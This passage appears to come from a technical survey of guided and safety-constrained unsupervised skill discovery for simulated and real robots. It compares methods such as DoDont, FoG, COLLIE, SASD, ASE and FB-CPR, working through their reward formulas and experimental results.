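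With multiplication, the designer also doesn't have to choose a scale for w, because multiplying w by a constant scales every return equally and doesn't change the ranking of skills. An added term needs a weight to balance safety against distance, and the right weight may change as φ develops and a typical step earns more reward. Hussonnois and colleagues found that as they raised such a weight, η, the skills matched the teacher's preferences better but covered less of the room. They consider this trade-off unavoidable, and they offer a version of HaSD that learns skills for several values of η at once so that the user can choose afterwards.

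These results make multiplication a sensible default, at least when hazards are large. Neither comparison included a hazard that is quick to cross but does serious damage, such as a strip of broken glass or a flight of stairs. Judging from the arithmetic, an added penalty or a hard constraint would work better for those.

### How low the weight should go

FoG usually gives desirable states a weight of 1 and undesirable states a lower weight, the floor α. With α = 1, FoG is identical to METRA. With α = 0, the agent gets no reward in undesirable states, which seems the obvious choice for avoiding them. Yang and colleagues tried floors of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 on the cheetah. The robot flipped more often as the floor rose.

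The results for the quadruped were different. With α = 0, it flipped in less than 20 per cent of cases but hardly ever left the starting area. When Yang and colleagues weakened the penalty by raising α to 0.1, the robot stopped flipping and covered much more ground. A plausible reason is that a four-legged robot spends much of its early training on its back or side. If the reward is zero for all of that time, it doesn't distinguish useful movements from useless ones. A tenth of the usual reward is enough for the robot to learn how to move, and the same progress upright still earns ten times as much.

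In the example of the round hole, a floor of α reduces the penalty for crossing from 24 to 24(1 − α). When α is 0.1, the penalty is 21.6, still far more than that for the detour, and the agent would prefer to cross only if α exceeded about 0.85. A floor of 0.5 did cause problems for the cheetah, although by this calculation it should be harmless. The calculation assumes that the agent can already do both things equally well. A robot that discovers rolling before running can immediately collect half the usual reward, and it may never learn to run.

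Kim and colleagues had a similar result with a floor of 0.5 on their own quadruped. To test whether it is enough to encourage good behaviour without discouraging bad behaviour, they replaced every classifier output below 0.5 with 0.5. The running score dropped early in training, and the robot took a long time to learn the desired behaviour. The two quadruped experiments used different inputs and signals, so they don't identify a best value, but they suggest that a small positive floor is safer than zero or 0.5.

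An agent can stop moving when too many states have a low weight, just as it can when the minimum weight is too low. When Yang and colleagues combined several intentions, a state received the full weight only if it satisfied all of them. In their experience, an agent with several intentions may fulfil one and ignore the rest, or stop moving entirely, because so few states still earn a full reward. For example, when they asked the cheetah both not to flip and to stay out of the area on the right, it learned not to flip but still went to the right.

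### When guidance should begin

An agent that hasn't yet learned to move produces little behaviour worth judging, so HaSD starts with the distance reward alone. Hussonnois and colleagues set η to zero for the first 30,000 steps in the two-dimensional room and the first 150,000 with simulated robots, which is at most 3 per cent of training. The program starts collecting comparisons only after this period.

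Luan and colleagues phase guidance in gradually. In training round e of E, COLLIE replaces w(s) with

w_e(s) = (1 − β_e)·w(s) + β_e, where β_e = max(0, 1 − k_β·e/E)

At first β_e is close to 1, so every state has a weight of about 1 and the agent explores as METRA would. As β_e shrinks, the weights depend more on the human signal. The constant k_β sets how quickly this happens. When k_β is 5, guidance reaches full strength after a fifth of training, and when it is 3, after a third. If k_β is infinite, guidance is at full strength from the start.

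On Ant Hole, coverage was 992 without the schedule, 1,149 with k_β = 5 and 1,042 with k_β = 3. Luan and colleagues conclude that a gradual start helps as long as it isn't too slow. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the standard deviations on this task range from 127 to 321, and the best setting on Ant Range was 10, not 5.

In the published settings, training on Ant lasts 10,000 rounds, so with k_β = 5 the schedule ends at round 2,000. But the first human labels arrive only after a warm-up of 2,000 rounds. If the test used these settings, the schedule was over by the time there was any human signal to phase in. The runs with k_β = 5, k_β = 10 and no schedule should then have behaved in much the same way, and the differences between them would be chance. Only k_β = 3 would have reduced the influence of the first labels, and it did slightly better than k_β = 5 on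 Ant North and worse on the other two tasks.

### Unexplored ground behind obstacles

Even with a perfect signal, guided agents leave some safe areas unexplored. In Ant Hole, COLLIE, an adapted version of DoDont, and the oracle all failed to reach the areas behind the holes. Luan and colleagues call these areas dead zones and attribute them to METRA's reward.

The agent that walked round the northern hole shows why. Once it is level with the centre, 12 units to one side, its best move is to walk due north for the rest of the episode, because turning in behind the hole would take steps that earn no reward. A code that points slightly east sends the agent round the eastern side and then away to the north-east, and one that points slightly west sends it round the western side and away to the north-west. If φ(s) = s, no code leads into the strip directly behind the hole. The strip is 24 units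 wide, as wide as the hole, and doesn't narrow with distance.

METRA's unguided robots reach the ground behind the holes by walking straight through them. They visited about 1,780 safe cells, while the oracle's figures imply about 1,310. Guidance kept the robots out of the holes, but they covered roughly a quarter less safe ground, and much of what they missed was presumably behind the holes. Safe state coverage doesn't reflect this loss because the oracle offsets it by visiting almost no unsafe cells.

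Luan and colleagues trained COLLIE with a four-dimensional code to check whether two dimensions were too few to describe routes that bend, but the areas stayed empty. Even with more dimensions, the agent is still rewarded for travelling in one latent direction per skill. Luan and colleagues suggest combining the distance reward with a novelty bonus, for instance for states that the agent has rarely visited or can't yet predict. A controller that switches codes partway through an episode could also steer the robot in behind a hole, but the robot would be relying on a policy that was never trained there.

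## Guidance from rules written in advance

Rules written before training need no videos, labels or human judges. Most of the oracle's robots stayed out of the holes because its rule specified in advance where the holes were. Such a rule can serve as a weight on the distance reward, a limit on how often the agent may do something, or a minimum score on a task.

### Hand-coded weights

Kim and colleagues compared DoDont with a hand-coded alternative to find out whether its videos were worth collecting. They wrote a reward function for the behaviour they wanted, rescaled it to keep it positive, and multiplied METRA's reward by the result. Yang and colleagues later used the same baseline under the name METRA+.

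METRA+ does very well when the rule describes a region. Both groups marked part of the floor as hazardous and gave it a weight of 0, and gave the safe part a weight of 1. In both papers, METRA+ had the best safe state coverage of any method, including the ones the papers introduced. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the cheetah avoided the forbidden side perfectly.

The results are worse when the rule describes a way of moving. With running speed as the weight, METRA+ worked on the cheetah but struggled on the quadruped, which has twice as many joints to control. Kim and colleagues suspect that a single reward function can't capture all the desirable behaviours of a complex robot. A simpler reason may be that a quadruped that can't yet stand has almost no running speed, so its weight is close to zero, as with the zero floor that kept FoG's quadruped near its starting point.

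Both groups also tried using the running reward minus a penalty for flipping. This failed on the cheetah in both papers, but Yang and colleagues describe the failure inconsistently. Their text says the robot settles into static poses and rarely flips, while a figure caption lists METRA+ among the methods that flip often. Kim and colleagues blame a conflict between the two terms. The cheetah has to move to earn the running reward, but early in training its movements sometimes tip it over and trigger the penalty, so the agent can't easily learn which part of its behaviour was good.

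An example shows how the terms get mixed up. Suppose each term ranges from 0 to 1, and the designer keeps the weight from going negative by using w = (run − flip + 1)/2, one of several possible rescalings.

| Behaviour | Run | Flip | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running upright at full speed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Standing upright | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rolling at full speed | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lying still on its back | 0 | 1 | 0 |

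Rolling fast gets the same weight as standing properly because the speed makes up for flipping over. The weight multiplies the distance reward, and a rolling robot covers ground, so rolling gets half as much reward as running. This is the same as setting the floor α to 0.5, which led to more flipping in Yang and colleagues' tests.

The running term is also largely redundant, because METRA already rewards the agent for traveling. A weight of 1 for upright states and a small weight for flipped states would express the same preference without terms that cancel each other out. A language model wrote a rule of this kind for Yang and colleagues, using a single threshold on the angle of the cheetah's body, and their state-based cheetah stopped rolling. So posture isn't necessarily harder to specify than location, and the difficulty seems to come from adding and subtracting preferences.

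Kim and colleagues saw a similar problem in the simulated kitchen, where they used the sum of the rewards for six tasks as the weight. The robot arm completed fewer tasks than it did with DoDont, and they again attributed this to combining several signals into one number.

### Limits instead of prices

With a weight or a penalty, the designer has to decide how much a violation should reduce the reward. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots controlled by vision-language-action models, avoids a fixed penalty because the balance between reward and safety would then depend on a weight chosen by hand. The designer can instead set a limit on violations and let the training program determine the size of the penalty.

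The designer defines a cost for each state, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a budget for the total cost. The agent then trains two networks, called critics, one to predict future reward and the other to predict future cost. The policy maximizes predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier like the one that enforces METRA's distance bound. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that λ grows whenever the policy exceeds its budget.

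Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, applied this to skill discovery. (They are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who developed DoDont.) Their method, SASD, trained a simulated two-armed robot called AMBIDEX to handle a box on a table. A state counts as unsafe if any of the following happens:

- a joint goes past 95 per cent of its range;
- a joint turns faster than 10 radians per second;
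- a contact force of 100 newtons or more acts on the robot;
- a hand moves faster than 2 metres per second;
- the box leaves the area the robot can reach.

Let I(s) be 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The safety critic learns to satisfy

Q_safe(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s))·γ·E[Q_safe(s′,a′)]

where γ is a discount slightly below 1. The critic's output is 1 if the robot is already breaking a rule. If the robot is certain to break one in ten steps and γ is 0.99, the output is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and if the chance is only one half, it is 0.45. The factor (1 − I(s)) ends the count at the first violation. The critic therefore estimates the probability that the robot will ever break a rule, with distant violations counting for less.

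The policy and the multiplier then pull in opposite directions on one objective:

maximize over π, minimize over λ ≥ 0: E[ Q_skill(s,a,z) − λ(Q_safe(s,a) − ε) ]

Q_skill is the usual critic for the skill reward, and ε is the risk the user will accept. Each round of training goes like this:

1. Draw three codes, run each for 100 steps in a row, and record which states break a rule.
2. Update φ and compute LSD's reward.
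3. Update the safety critic from the recorded violations.
4. Update the policy to increase skill reward minus λ times predicted risk.
5. Raise λ if the average predicted risk is above ε, and lower it otherwise.

As in LSD's robot-arm experiments, φ receives information only about the object, here the position and orientation of the box. The three codes per episode matter because a controller will later switch between skills, and a push that is safe when the robot starts at rest may not be safe when its arms are still swinging from the previous skill.

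Kim, Kwon and colleagues first define their constraint as a limit on the share of states that are unsafe, then use the critic as a stand-in. The two measures can differ widely. If a robot breaks a rule at random in one step out of 100, only 1 per cent of its states are unsafe, but it will break at least one rule in about 95 per cent of 300-step episodes. The critic's version makes more sense for a robot that one hard collision can wreck.

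### How safe the skills were

Kim, Kwon and colleagues measured a safety rate, the share of episodes in which the robot breaks no rule. This is stricter than the safe state ratio, since a single violation makes the whole episode count as unsafe. They trained 16,000 simulated robots in parallel for up to 12 hours on one graphics processor and compared several values of ε.

The safety rate rose as ε fell, as expected. Without the constraint, the robot kept pushing the box out of reach and exceeded the contact force limit. The skill reward at the end of training showed no clear relation to the safety rate, so the constraint seemed to reduce diversity only slightly. The researchers don't expect this to hold for other rules or other robots, and the Ant Hole results support their doubt, since guidance there reduced how much of the safe area the robots covered.

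The skills stayed about equally safe when the robot switched between them more or less often than in training. In episodes longer than those in training, the safety rate gradually dropped but remained above 90 per cent.

The most useful result came from later tasks, in which Kim, Kwon and colleagues trained controllers to move the box to a target position, turn it to a target orientation, or both. The controller's reward was the negative distance to the target, with no term for safety. With skills learned without the constraint, the robot broke a rule in almost every episode. With SASD's skills, it was safer, performed the tasks better and learned them faster. It also outperformed an agent that learned each task from scratch with its own safety critic. The researchers suggest that the safe skills left the controller with fewer useless options to search through.

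A written constraint is attractive for skill discovery because people write it once and it benefits every later task. Kim, Kwon and colleagues add on the project page that a person can steer the robot safely by choosing skills in real time.

However, a rate just above 90 per cent still allows a violation in almost one episode in ten. An earlier abstract of the work, *Safety-Guaranteed Skill Discovery for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, claimed "safety guarantees", which is too strong for a method that trains a policy to avoid risks predicted by a neural network. The critic can be wrong, and λ responds to violations only after they happen. The critic also learned to predict violations from thousands of simulated robots that broke the rules. All the experiments took place in simulation, where violations do no physical damage.

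### A safe guide for an unknown task

A controller that only chooses among fixed skills can't do anything the skills don't contain. If the task needs something new, the agent has to keep learning, possibly in a place where collisions do real damage. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, address this case. (This is also a different group from the one behind FoG.)

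The guide is a policy trained first, without a task, in a laboratory or simulator. It receives a cost for unsafe interactions. Its reward is the distance it moves at each step, and it also has an incentive to act randomly, so it learns to roam widely within a cost budget. When the task becomes known, a second policy, the student, learns it in the real environment with the guide's help.

The guide helps in two ways. First, the student's reward includes an extra term, β·log π_guide(a|s), which is higher when the student takes actions that the guide would probably take. The weight β is the student's own safety multiplier. It rises while the student exceeds its safety limit and falls once the student behaves safely, so the pressure to imitate the guide fades. Second, the guide can act in the student's place. Under control-switch, the better of two schemes, the student acts until its first unsafe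 interaction, and then the guide acts for the rest of the episode.

Yang, Simão and colleagues prove that a policy that is safe in the training environment is also safe in the real one, but only under strong conditions. The available actions must be the same, the real cost budget must be at least as large as in training, and the guide's simplified view of the real environment must contain everything that affects future costs. For example, the view can include the positions of the robot and the danger and omit the goal's, but it can't omit a wet floor that makes the robot slide.

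The experiments used Safety Gym environments with a goal to reach, hazards and fragile vases. The simplest of three settings had one hazard in a fixed place. The hardest had eight hazards and a vase, and their positions changed every episode. The researchers ran each experiment ten times and tracked the cost both during training and at the end.

Only the guide with control-switch and EGPO stayed within the budget throughout training on the new task, and EGPO relies on an expert already trained on that task. Agents that learned from scratch under the same constraint started out unsafe in every setting, and in the hardest one they never became safe. Starting the student from a pre-trained safe policy didn't help either, apparently because the policy changed too much once it received a new reward.

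Other tests showed that both kinds of help matter. A student that imitated the guide but always chose its own actions exceeded the budget early on, while one that learned only from the guide's actions never found a safe policy that performed well. A guide trained only to act randomly was safe but stayed in a small area, and its student took longer to learn the task.

In these results, "safe" means that the average total cost of an episode stays within a budget. The budget allows a few violations, so control-switch can wait for the first one before it brings in the guide. That would be acceptable for bumping into a vase but not for driving off a roof. The results also exclude violations during the guide's own training. The researchers argue that one guide can serve many tasks, so the effort of training it is shared among them, but the training still requires a simulator or laboratory that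 reproduces the real hazards.

The guide is a single policy, not a set of skills. Yang, Simão and colleagues mention skill discovery and sets of diverse policies as ways to improve the guide's exploration.

### Requiring a good score first

Cost constraints only rule behaviors out, whereas SMERL, DGPO and DOMiNO start from a task with a known reward and look for different ways to do it well. The aim is usually robustness, since if the environment changes and one way stops working, another may still work.

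As Kim and colleagues implement SMERL, the reward at each step is

r = r_task + α·1[R(π) ≥ R* − ε]·q(z|s)

The bracket equals 1 if the policy's return R(π) comes within ε of the best known return R*, and 0 otherwise. q(z|s) is a discriminator like DIAYN's. Suppose R* is 1,000 and ε is 100. A skill with a return of 850 gets only the task reward, so training pushes it to do the task better. A skill with a return of 920 also gets a bonus for being recognisable.

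DGPO likewise combines a task reward with a diversity bonus, but it compares each skill with whichever other skill is most easily confused with it:

min over z′ ≠ z of log[ q(z|s′) / (q(z|s′) + q(z′|s′)) ]

Here, z′ is another code and s′ is the next state. The bonus is about −0.69 if the discriminator can't distinguish the two skills, and it approaches 0 as they become distinct. If a skill has one near-duplicate, differing from most of the others therefore doesn't raise its bonus. DOMiNO treats the required score as a constraint.

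All three methods need a reward before training starts, because they compare the return with a threshold. SMERL also needs R*, which usually means training an ordinary agent on the task first. This removes much of the benefit of learning skills before the task is known. Kim and colleagues replaced the task reward with a guidance signal from their video classifier, but the results were poor. When the signal marked half of the floor as hazardous, SMERL and DGPO learned to stay almost still on the safe side. In the kitchen, they learned two or three of the six tasks.

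The mutual-information bonus may not be the only reason a robot fails to learn to move. If the signal only rewards avoiding danger, the robot can score well by standing still on safe ground.

### Constraints on real robots

The word "constraint" in this literature doesn't always refer to safety. Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Skill Discovery*, deployed a skill policy on a real ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and it could walk accurately to arbitrary points without further training. Their constraint is a bound on latent distance like the one in LSD. They also replaced the incentive to travel as far as possible in latent space with one to match a given length, and report that this made the robot's movements more stable and easier to control. Apart from the discovery reward, they used only the standard regularization rewards. Rewarding less extreme movement can therefore make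 skills more usable even without a safety rule.

URSA, the method from *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, has an actual safety constraint and trains on the physical robot, a four-legged Unitree A1. Its designers define a set of safe states by hand, which in the main experiment means an upright posture. They also write a cost function c(s) that is zero or negative in safe states and positive elsewhere. Training then requires

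C(s,z) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ) ] ≤ 0

for every skill. How strict this is depends on the cost function. If upright states cost −1 and fallen ones +1, a skill could spend almost half its time on the ground and still satisfy the constraint. If upright states cost exactly 0, any chance of a fall would violate it.

URSA also filters what the robot practises. It keeps a repertoire of 4,096 feature vectors, each a short summary of the robot's posture, and adds a vector only if the robot was in a safe state at the time. It draws later codes from a distribution fitted to this repertoire, so the robot mostly tries behaviours similar to those it has already performed safely.

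The robot collected five hours of real experience. At 20 decisions per second, that is at most 360,000 steps. Luan and colleagues' simulated Ant took 16 million steps, which would take a real robot more than nine days at the same rate. URSA needs fewer real steps because it learns a model of the robot's dynamics and trains mostly on movements predicted by that model.

Unlike reward-free methods, URSA rewards forward speed and stability. It searches for many different ways to achieve them, which makes it similar to DOMiNO. In simulation, its skills covered four times as many combinations of average joint angles as those of the two methods it was compared with. One of these, DOMiNiC, learns eight skills that must all perform close to the best on the task.

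The researchers then disabled joints or whole legs and let the robot search its repertoire for a gait that still worked. URSA did better than all the alternatives in 5 of 9 simulated damage scenarios and 3 of 5 real ones, although the real results come from only two runs. In simulation, it beat DOMiNiC when an upper-leg joint failed, but DOMiNiC did better when entire legs failed, so a high minimum score seems worth some loss of variety when the damage is severe. These tests measure how useful the skills are, but measuring how much the constraint reduced falls would take a comparison with the same robot trained without it.

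### What the rule's author has to know

People can check written rules before the robot moves. An engineer who reads SASD's list can object that 100 newtons is too much, and anyone who works through the run-minus-flip formula can see that rolling fast scores as high as standing. Nobody can check a trained classifier by reading it. Rules also need no labels, though they take engineering time. SASD's user has to choose ε and the limits for five rules.

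A rule covers only what its author thought of. None of SASD's five rules would stop the robot from trapping a person's fingers under the box with a force of 90 newtons. The skill reward makes such gaps more serious because the agent gains by moving the box far and fast. It loses nothing until it reaches a limit, so moving its hands at 1.9 metres per second is as acceptable as keeping them still.

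Rules can also forbid too much. Kim, Kwon and colleagues point out that a rule keeping the box within reach makes sense for their tasks but would prevent the robot from learning to throw. The limits on force and speed suit almost any task, so they are a better choice when nobody knows what the tasks will be.

The designer also needs variables to express the rule. A simulator provides exact positions, joint speeds and contact forces, but a real robot needs sensors to measure them, and a rule about a region is useless if the robot can't determine its own position. Some goals have no obvious variables. When Yang and colleagues wanted a humanoid to move in a "twisted" posture, they had no formula to measure whether it had succeeded, so they asked ten people to watch pairs of videos and choose the more twisted robot.

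## Guidance from demonstrations

Someone who can't write a rule for a gait can often show an example of it. A recording of a running robot contains details of timing and balance that are hard to put into a formula. But the recording doesn't indicate which details matter, and the main methods differ in how they determine which ones do.

### Choosing which differences count

DIAYN's designers had to choose by hand which part of the state the discriminator would receive. Klemsdal, Herland and Murad (2021), in *Learning Task Agnostic Skills with Data-driven Guidance*, used recordings to make that choice. Their method, DDG, multiplies the state s by a matrix χ to get a shorter vector, e = χs. A classifier predicts from e whether the state came from an expert policy or from one that acts at random. They train the classifier and χ together, then discard the classifier, keep χ, and run DIAYN with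 q(z|e) in place of q(z|s), so skills earn reward only for differences that appear in e.

The first test used a point moving in a square room. The expert had learned to go towards the lower right, and the data consisted of ten expert and ten random trajectories of 100 steps each. The projection reduced the position to one number. Plain DIAYN's ten skills spread out in all directions. DDG's skills lined up along the learned axis but also wandered widely to either side of it, because sideways movement doesn't change e.

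That sideways freedom limits what DDG can exclude. If e = x − y, for example, the positions (5, 3) and (9, 7) both give 2, so a hazard at (9, 7) has no effect on the reward. Skills at the opposite end of the axis from the expert are also just as recognisable as those at the expert's end. On HalfCheetah, where every expert ran forwards, the best forward skill covered 178 units and the best backward one 186. DDG can remove a kind of variation, but it can't mark any value as bad. If body angle helped the classifier tell experts from random policies that fall over, the angle would enter the projection, and DIAYN's reward would then encourage some skills to be upright and others upside down.

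On HalfCheetah, DDG extended the range of distances the skills covered. With a projection to five numbers, the farthest-travelling of 50 skills averaged 129 units backwards and 121 forwards, compared with 10 and 77 for plain DIAYN. Most skills gained little, since the middle half still finished within about 7 units of the start after 1,000 steps. On Ant, hardly any skill moved. The projection included the speeds of all eight joints as well as the body's speed, and joint speeds presumably differ between expert and random movement too. Twitching one joint is much easier than walking, so DDG had the same weakness as DIAYN, which can tell skills apart by small movements.

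### Eight videos and a classifier

DoDont keeps the classifier that DDG throws away. Kim and colleagues typically use four videos of wanted behaviour, the do's, and four of unwanted behaviour, the don'ts. The videos contain no actions or rewards. Each pair of neighbouring frames (s, s′) gets a label y, which is 1 if the pair comes from a do video and 0 if it comes from a don't. A neural network p̂ then learns to minimize

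L = −E[ y·log p̂(s,s′) + (1 − y)·log(1 − p̂(s,s′)) ]

For a pair from a do video, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. If both sets contribute equally many pairs, the best possible output is

p̂(s,s′) = p_do / (p_do + p_don't)

where p_do and p_don't measure how common such a pair is in each set. The output is near 1 for movements that occur only in the do's, near 0 for those that occur only in the don'ts, and 0.5 for those equally common in both. Kim and colleagues then freeze the network, and METRA runs as usual with the network's output multiplying the policy's reward.

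They ran four main tests. The policy's input and the colour of the floor differed between them, which turned out to be important.

| Test | Do's | Don'ts | Policy's input | Floor in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | running | random movement | body state | plain |
| Hazardous side | moving right | moving left | camera images | coloured |
| No flipping | running | rolling or flipping | body state | plain |
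| Kitchen | an entire public dataset | 10 videos of random movement | camera images | – |

In the running test, DoDont earned a higher running score than METRA on both the cheetah and the quadruped, and it covered more ground. In the hazard test, it explored the safe right-hand side and largely avoided the left, while METRA explored both sides. With videos of rolling and flipping as "don't" examples, both robots learned to run without doing either. In the kitchen, DoDont's skills completed more of the six target tasks than METRA's.

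These results required more than eight videos. To film the running robots, Kim and colleagues first trained expert agents for over two million steps on the true task reward, so the videos depended on the reward function they were meant to replace. A user with a robot that already runs wouldn't need this step. The kitchen test used all of D4RL's kitchen data as its do's, so it provides no evidence about learning from a few videos.

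Kim and colleagues also applied the classifier to a method that learns from stored data without acting in the environment. The guided version had a higher average than the unguided one on 26 of 32 task-dataset combinations. In this experiment, the do's were videos of the same tasks on which they later tested the agent, which they acknowledge is an advantage.

### Running where no video ran

DoDont's quadruped learned to run in all directions, although the running videos show only a few. It did so even with one "do" video and one "don't" video. This is because the classifier scales the reward, while the code z sets the direction in which the robot has to travel to receive any reward.

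Suppose that φ(s) = s, that the only video shows a robot running north, and that the classifier outputs 0.9 for running north. If the classifier has learned the gait but not the heading, it also outputs about 0.9 for running east. An agent whose code points east then earns 0.9 per unit by running east and perhaps 0.1 by rolling east. If the classifier has partly learned the heading, it might output only 0.3 for running east. Running east still earns more than rolling east, and running north earns nothing under this code, however closely it resembles the video. If the reward were for imitation alone, the agent would earn it by running north whatever its code.

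The plain floor presumably helped, since the pictures contained little information about where the robot was. The researchers used the coloured floor in the hazard test because they wanted location to matter there.

Kim and colleagues found that a floor of 0.5 slowed the quadruped's learning, and they conclude that penalizing the don'ts is important. However, the classifier in that test still learned from don't videos, so the result concerns the size of the penalty and leaves open whether the videos are necessary.

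### States unlike the videos

Yang and colleagues tested DoDont on the camera-based cheetah with a coloured floor, giving the policy and the classifier the same kind of image. They trained the classifier on eight videos of their own FoG agents until its accuracy exceeded 97 per cent. The cheetah still flipped in more than 35 per cent of episodes, about half METRA's rate. The classifier relied on the colour of the ground instead of the cheetah's posture, and it gave high scores to flips that differed from those in the don't videos.

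Kim and colleagues had warned of this in an appendix. They used a plain floor in the videos so that colour couldn't serve as a shortcut. Since METRA can't learn diverse skills from images of a plain floor, they gave the policy the robot's body state instead. Yang and colleagues wanted every method to work from images alone, so they ran DoDont under conditions that its designers had avoided. The 35 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how DoDont performs in its intended set-up, but the failure isn't limited to coloured floors.

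Suppose the do's show a cheetah robot upright on blue ground and the don'ts show it upside down on orange ground. A classifier that outputs 1 for "upright" and one that outputs 1 for "blue" both label every frame correctly. If the robot then flips over on blue ground, it is in a state that appears in neither set of videos. There, p_do and p_don't are both zero, so the formula for the best output becomes 0/0 and the training loss doesn't constrain the output. The output depends on which feature the network learned, and we can't tell which one that was from high accuracy on the videos.

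Skill discovery makes such states hard to avoid. METRA rewards the agent for travelling far, so it soon reaches states unlike any in the eight short videos. The agent also learns to repeat whatever earns the most reward. If the classifier mistakes a flip for good behaviour, the agent flips more often, and a frozen classifier never corrects the mistake. Using a plain floor removes one shortcut, but someone has to anticipate that shortcut, and a real room also has shadows, furniture and changing light. More varied videos would help, as would retraining the classifier on data collected during learning, which Luan and colleagues later tried.

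In Yang and colleagues' hazard test on the cheetah, DoDont failed in another way. Its classifier distinguished left from right, but its outputs were uncertain for states at the start of an episode. Yang and colleagues suspect that this uncertainty hampered early exploration. That explanation is incomplete, because an output of 0.5 in both directions would halve every reward without changing which skill is best. DoDont did avoid the hazard on the quadruped, and Kim and colleagues had reported success on both robots, so the cheetah result may depend on the particular videos or on Yang and colleagues' own code for training the classifier.

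Label errors also hurt performance. When Yang and colleagues used a vision-language model to relabel the frames, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 70 per cent and the share of episodes with a flip rose to 50 per cent.

DoDont also needs videos from the environment where the agent will train. Kim and colleagues list this as a limitation, since such videos aren't readily available for real applications, and they propose using general videos or the output of video-generating models instead. A classifier trained on videos of real dogs would have the 0/0 problem in every frame from the robot's camera, unless it had learned something about running that applies across different bodies.

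### Training against the agent's own behaviour

An earlier method from computer animation doesn't leave this gap. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *ASE*, trained simulated characters on a dataset of over a hundred motion clips, with no labels and no examples of unwanted behaviour. Their objective is

maximize over π: −D_JS( d_π(s,s′) ‖ d_M(s,s′) ) + β·I(s,s′;z)

Here d_π describes how often each transition occurs in the agent's behaviour, and d_M describes how often it occurs in the clips. The first term makes the agent's movements look like the clips, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence D_JS, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ. The second term, weighted by β, is mutual information, as in DIAYN, and keeps the skills distinct.

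To estimate the divergence, ASE trains a discriminator to tell the agent's transitions from the dataset's. Its best output has the same form as DoDont's, with the agent's current behaviour in place of the don'ts:

D = p_M / (p_M + p_π)

If the agent starts flipping on blue ground and no clip shows this, p_π rises there while p_M stays at zero, so the discriminator's correct output is zero. The discriminator learns this as it keeps training on the agent's own flips, so a shortcut stops working once the agent exploits it.

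This also penalizes harmless new movements. If the clips show neither a fall nor a particular way of turning around, both lower the score. Peng and colleagues hoped to reduce this penalty by matching skills to the dataset as a whole instead of to each clip, so that skills could share its general character without copying any one movement. They trained with the equivalent of more than a decade of simulated experience.

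### Motion data at a larger scale

Later work combines this kind of discriminator with models that can take on a new task without further training. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) introduced FB-CPR in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* and used it to train Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated humanoid with 69 action dimensions. The data consisted of 8,902 motion-capture recordings of people, about 29 hours in total.

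FB-CPR learns two functions, F and B. The product F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s′) approximates how often skill z will visit s′ in future if it starts in s with action a. (The estimate is relative to how common s′ is in the stored data, and visits in the distant future count for less.) Multiplying these visits by the reward in each state and adding them up gives the expected return, which for any reward function r comes to

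F(s,a,z)ᵀz_r, where z_r = E[ B(s)·r(s) ]

A user can write a reward function, average B(s)·r(s) over stored states to get a code, and run the skill with that code. The code for reaching a pose g is B(g), and the code for imitating a recording is the average of B over its frames.

In principle, this covers every possible task. A network of limited size has to favour some, and without guidance it has little basis for choosing. FB-CPR uses the recordings to set this priority. The policy maximizes

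F(s,a,z)ᵀz + α·Q(s,a,z)

where Q predicts future reward from a discriminator like ASE's, and α is its weight. FB-CPR's discriminator also receives the code, so it can detect a state that occurs somewhere in the data but doesn't belong to the motion in question. Without the code, the humanoid followed recorded motions less well.

Tirinzoni and colleagues compared FB-CPR with ASE and with specialists trained separately on each task or motion.

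| Method | Mean return on 45 reward tasks | Goal poses reached | Test motions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 249.7 | 98% | 94% |
| FB-CPR | 151.7 | 48% | 83% |
| FB-CPR, larger network | 179.9 | 66% | 84% |
| ASE | 105.7 | 22% | 40% |

Staying close to human motion explains only part of the specialists' lead. FB-CPR also has to use one network for every task, and enlarging it from 25 million to 288 million parameters closed part of the gap. Some of the specialists' extra return is also of doubtful value. Fifty people who watched clips of both judged that they solved the reward tasks about equally often, but considered FB-CPR more human-like on 83 per cent of these tasks and the specialists on 4 per cent. A reward function for moving forward doesn't penalise flailing arms, so the recordings provide the missing guidance on how to move.

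The model does worse far from its data. It handles movements on the ground poorly, and its falls and some of its standing postures look unnatural.

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to a real robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid. They adapted 40 recordings of several minutes each to the robot's body and trained in simulation, varying masses, friction and sensor noise to prepare the policy for the real machine. The robot could then follow motions, reach poses and pursue written rewards without retraining. In simulated tests on motions from another dataset, the model followed the motions about as accurately as before, but its error in reaching poses was a third higher.

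They also added hand-written penalties, with a separate critic, for behaviour that can damage the hardware, such as pushing a joint to its limit. Recordings of human motion contain no information about when a particular motor will fail, so the kind of rule that SASD uses was still needed.

These recordings also cannot keep a robot out of a room, because both models describe the body relative to its own position and heading, so the same step looks identical wherever the robot takes it. The recordings guide how the robot moves, and something else has to restrict where it goes. DoDont's videos could do either, depending on whether the floor's appearance shows where the robot is.

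### Close to the data or far from it

In *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) argue that imitation conflicts with skill discovery, because imitation means matching the states in the data, while discovery should reach states that aren't in it. They propose a compromise called RGSD, which uses only 20 recordings of walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching.

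RGSD fixes the skill space before the agent moves at all. An encoder μ maps each state to a point on a sphere of radius 1. Its training pulls frames of the same recording together and pushes frames of different recordings apart, until each recording occupies its own direction. The agent then trains with DIAYN's reward, which in this space becomes

r = κ·μ(s)ᵀz + C

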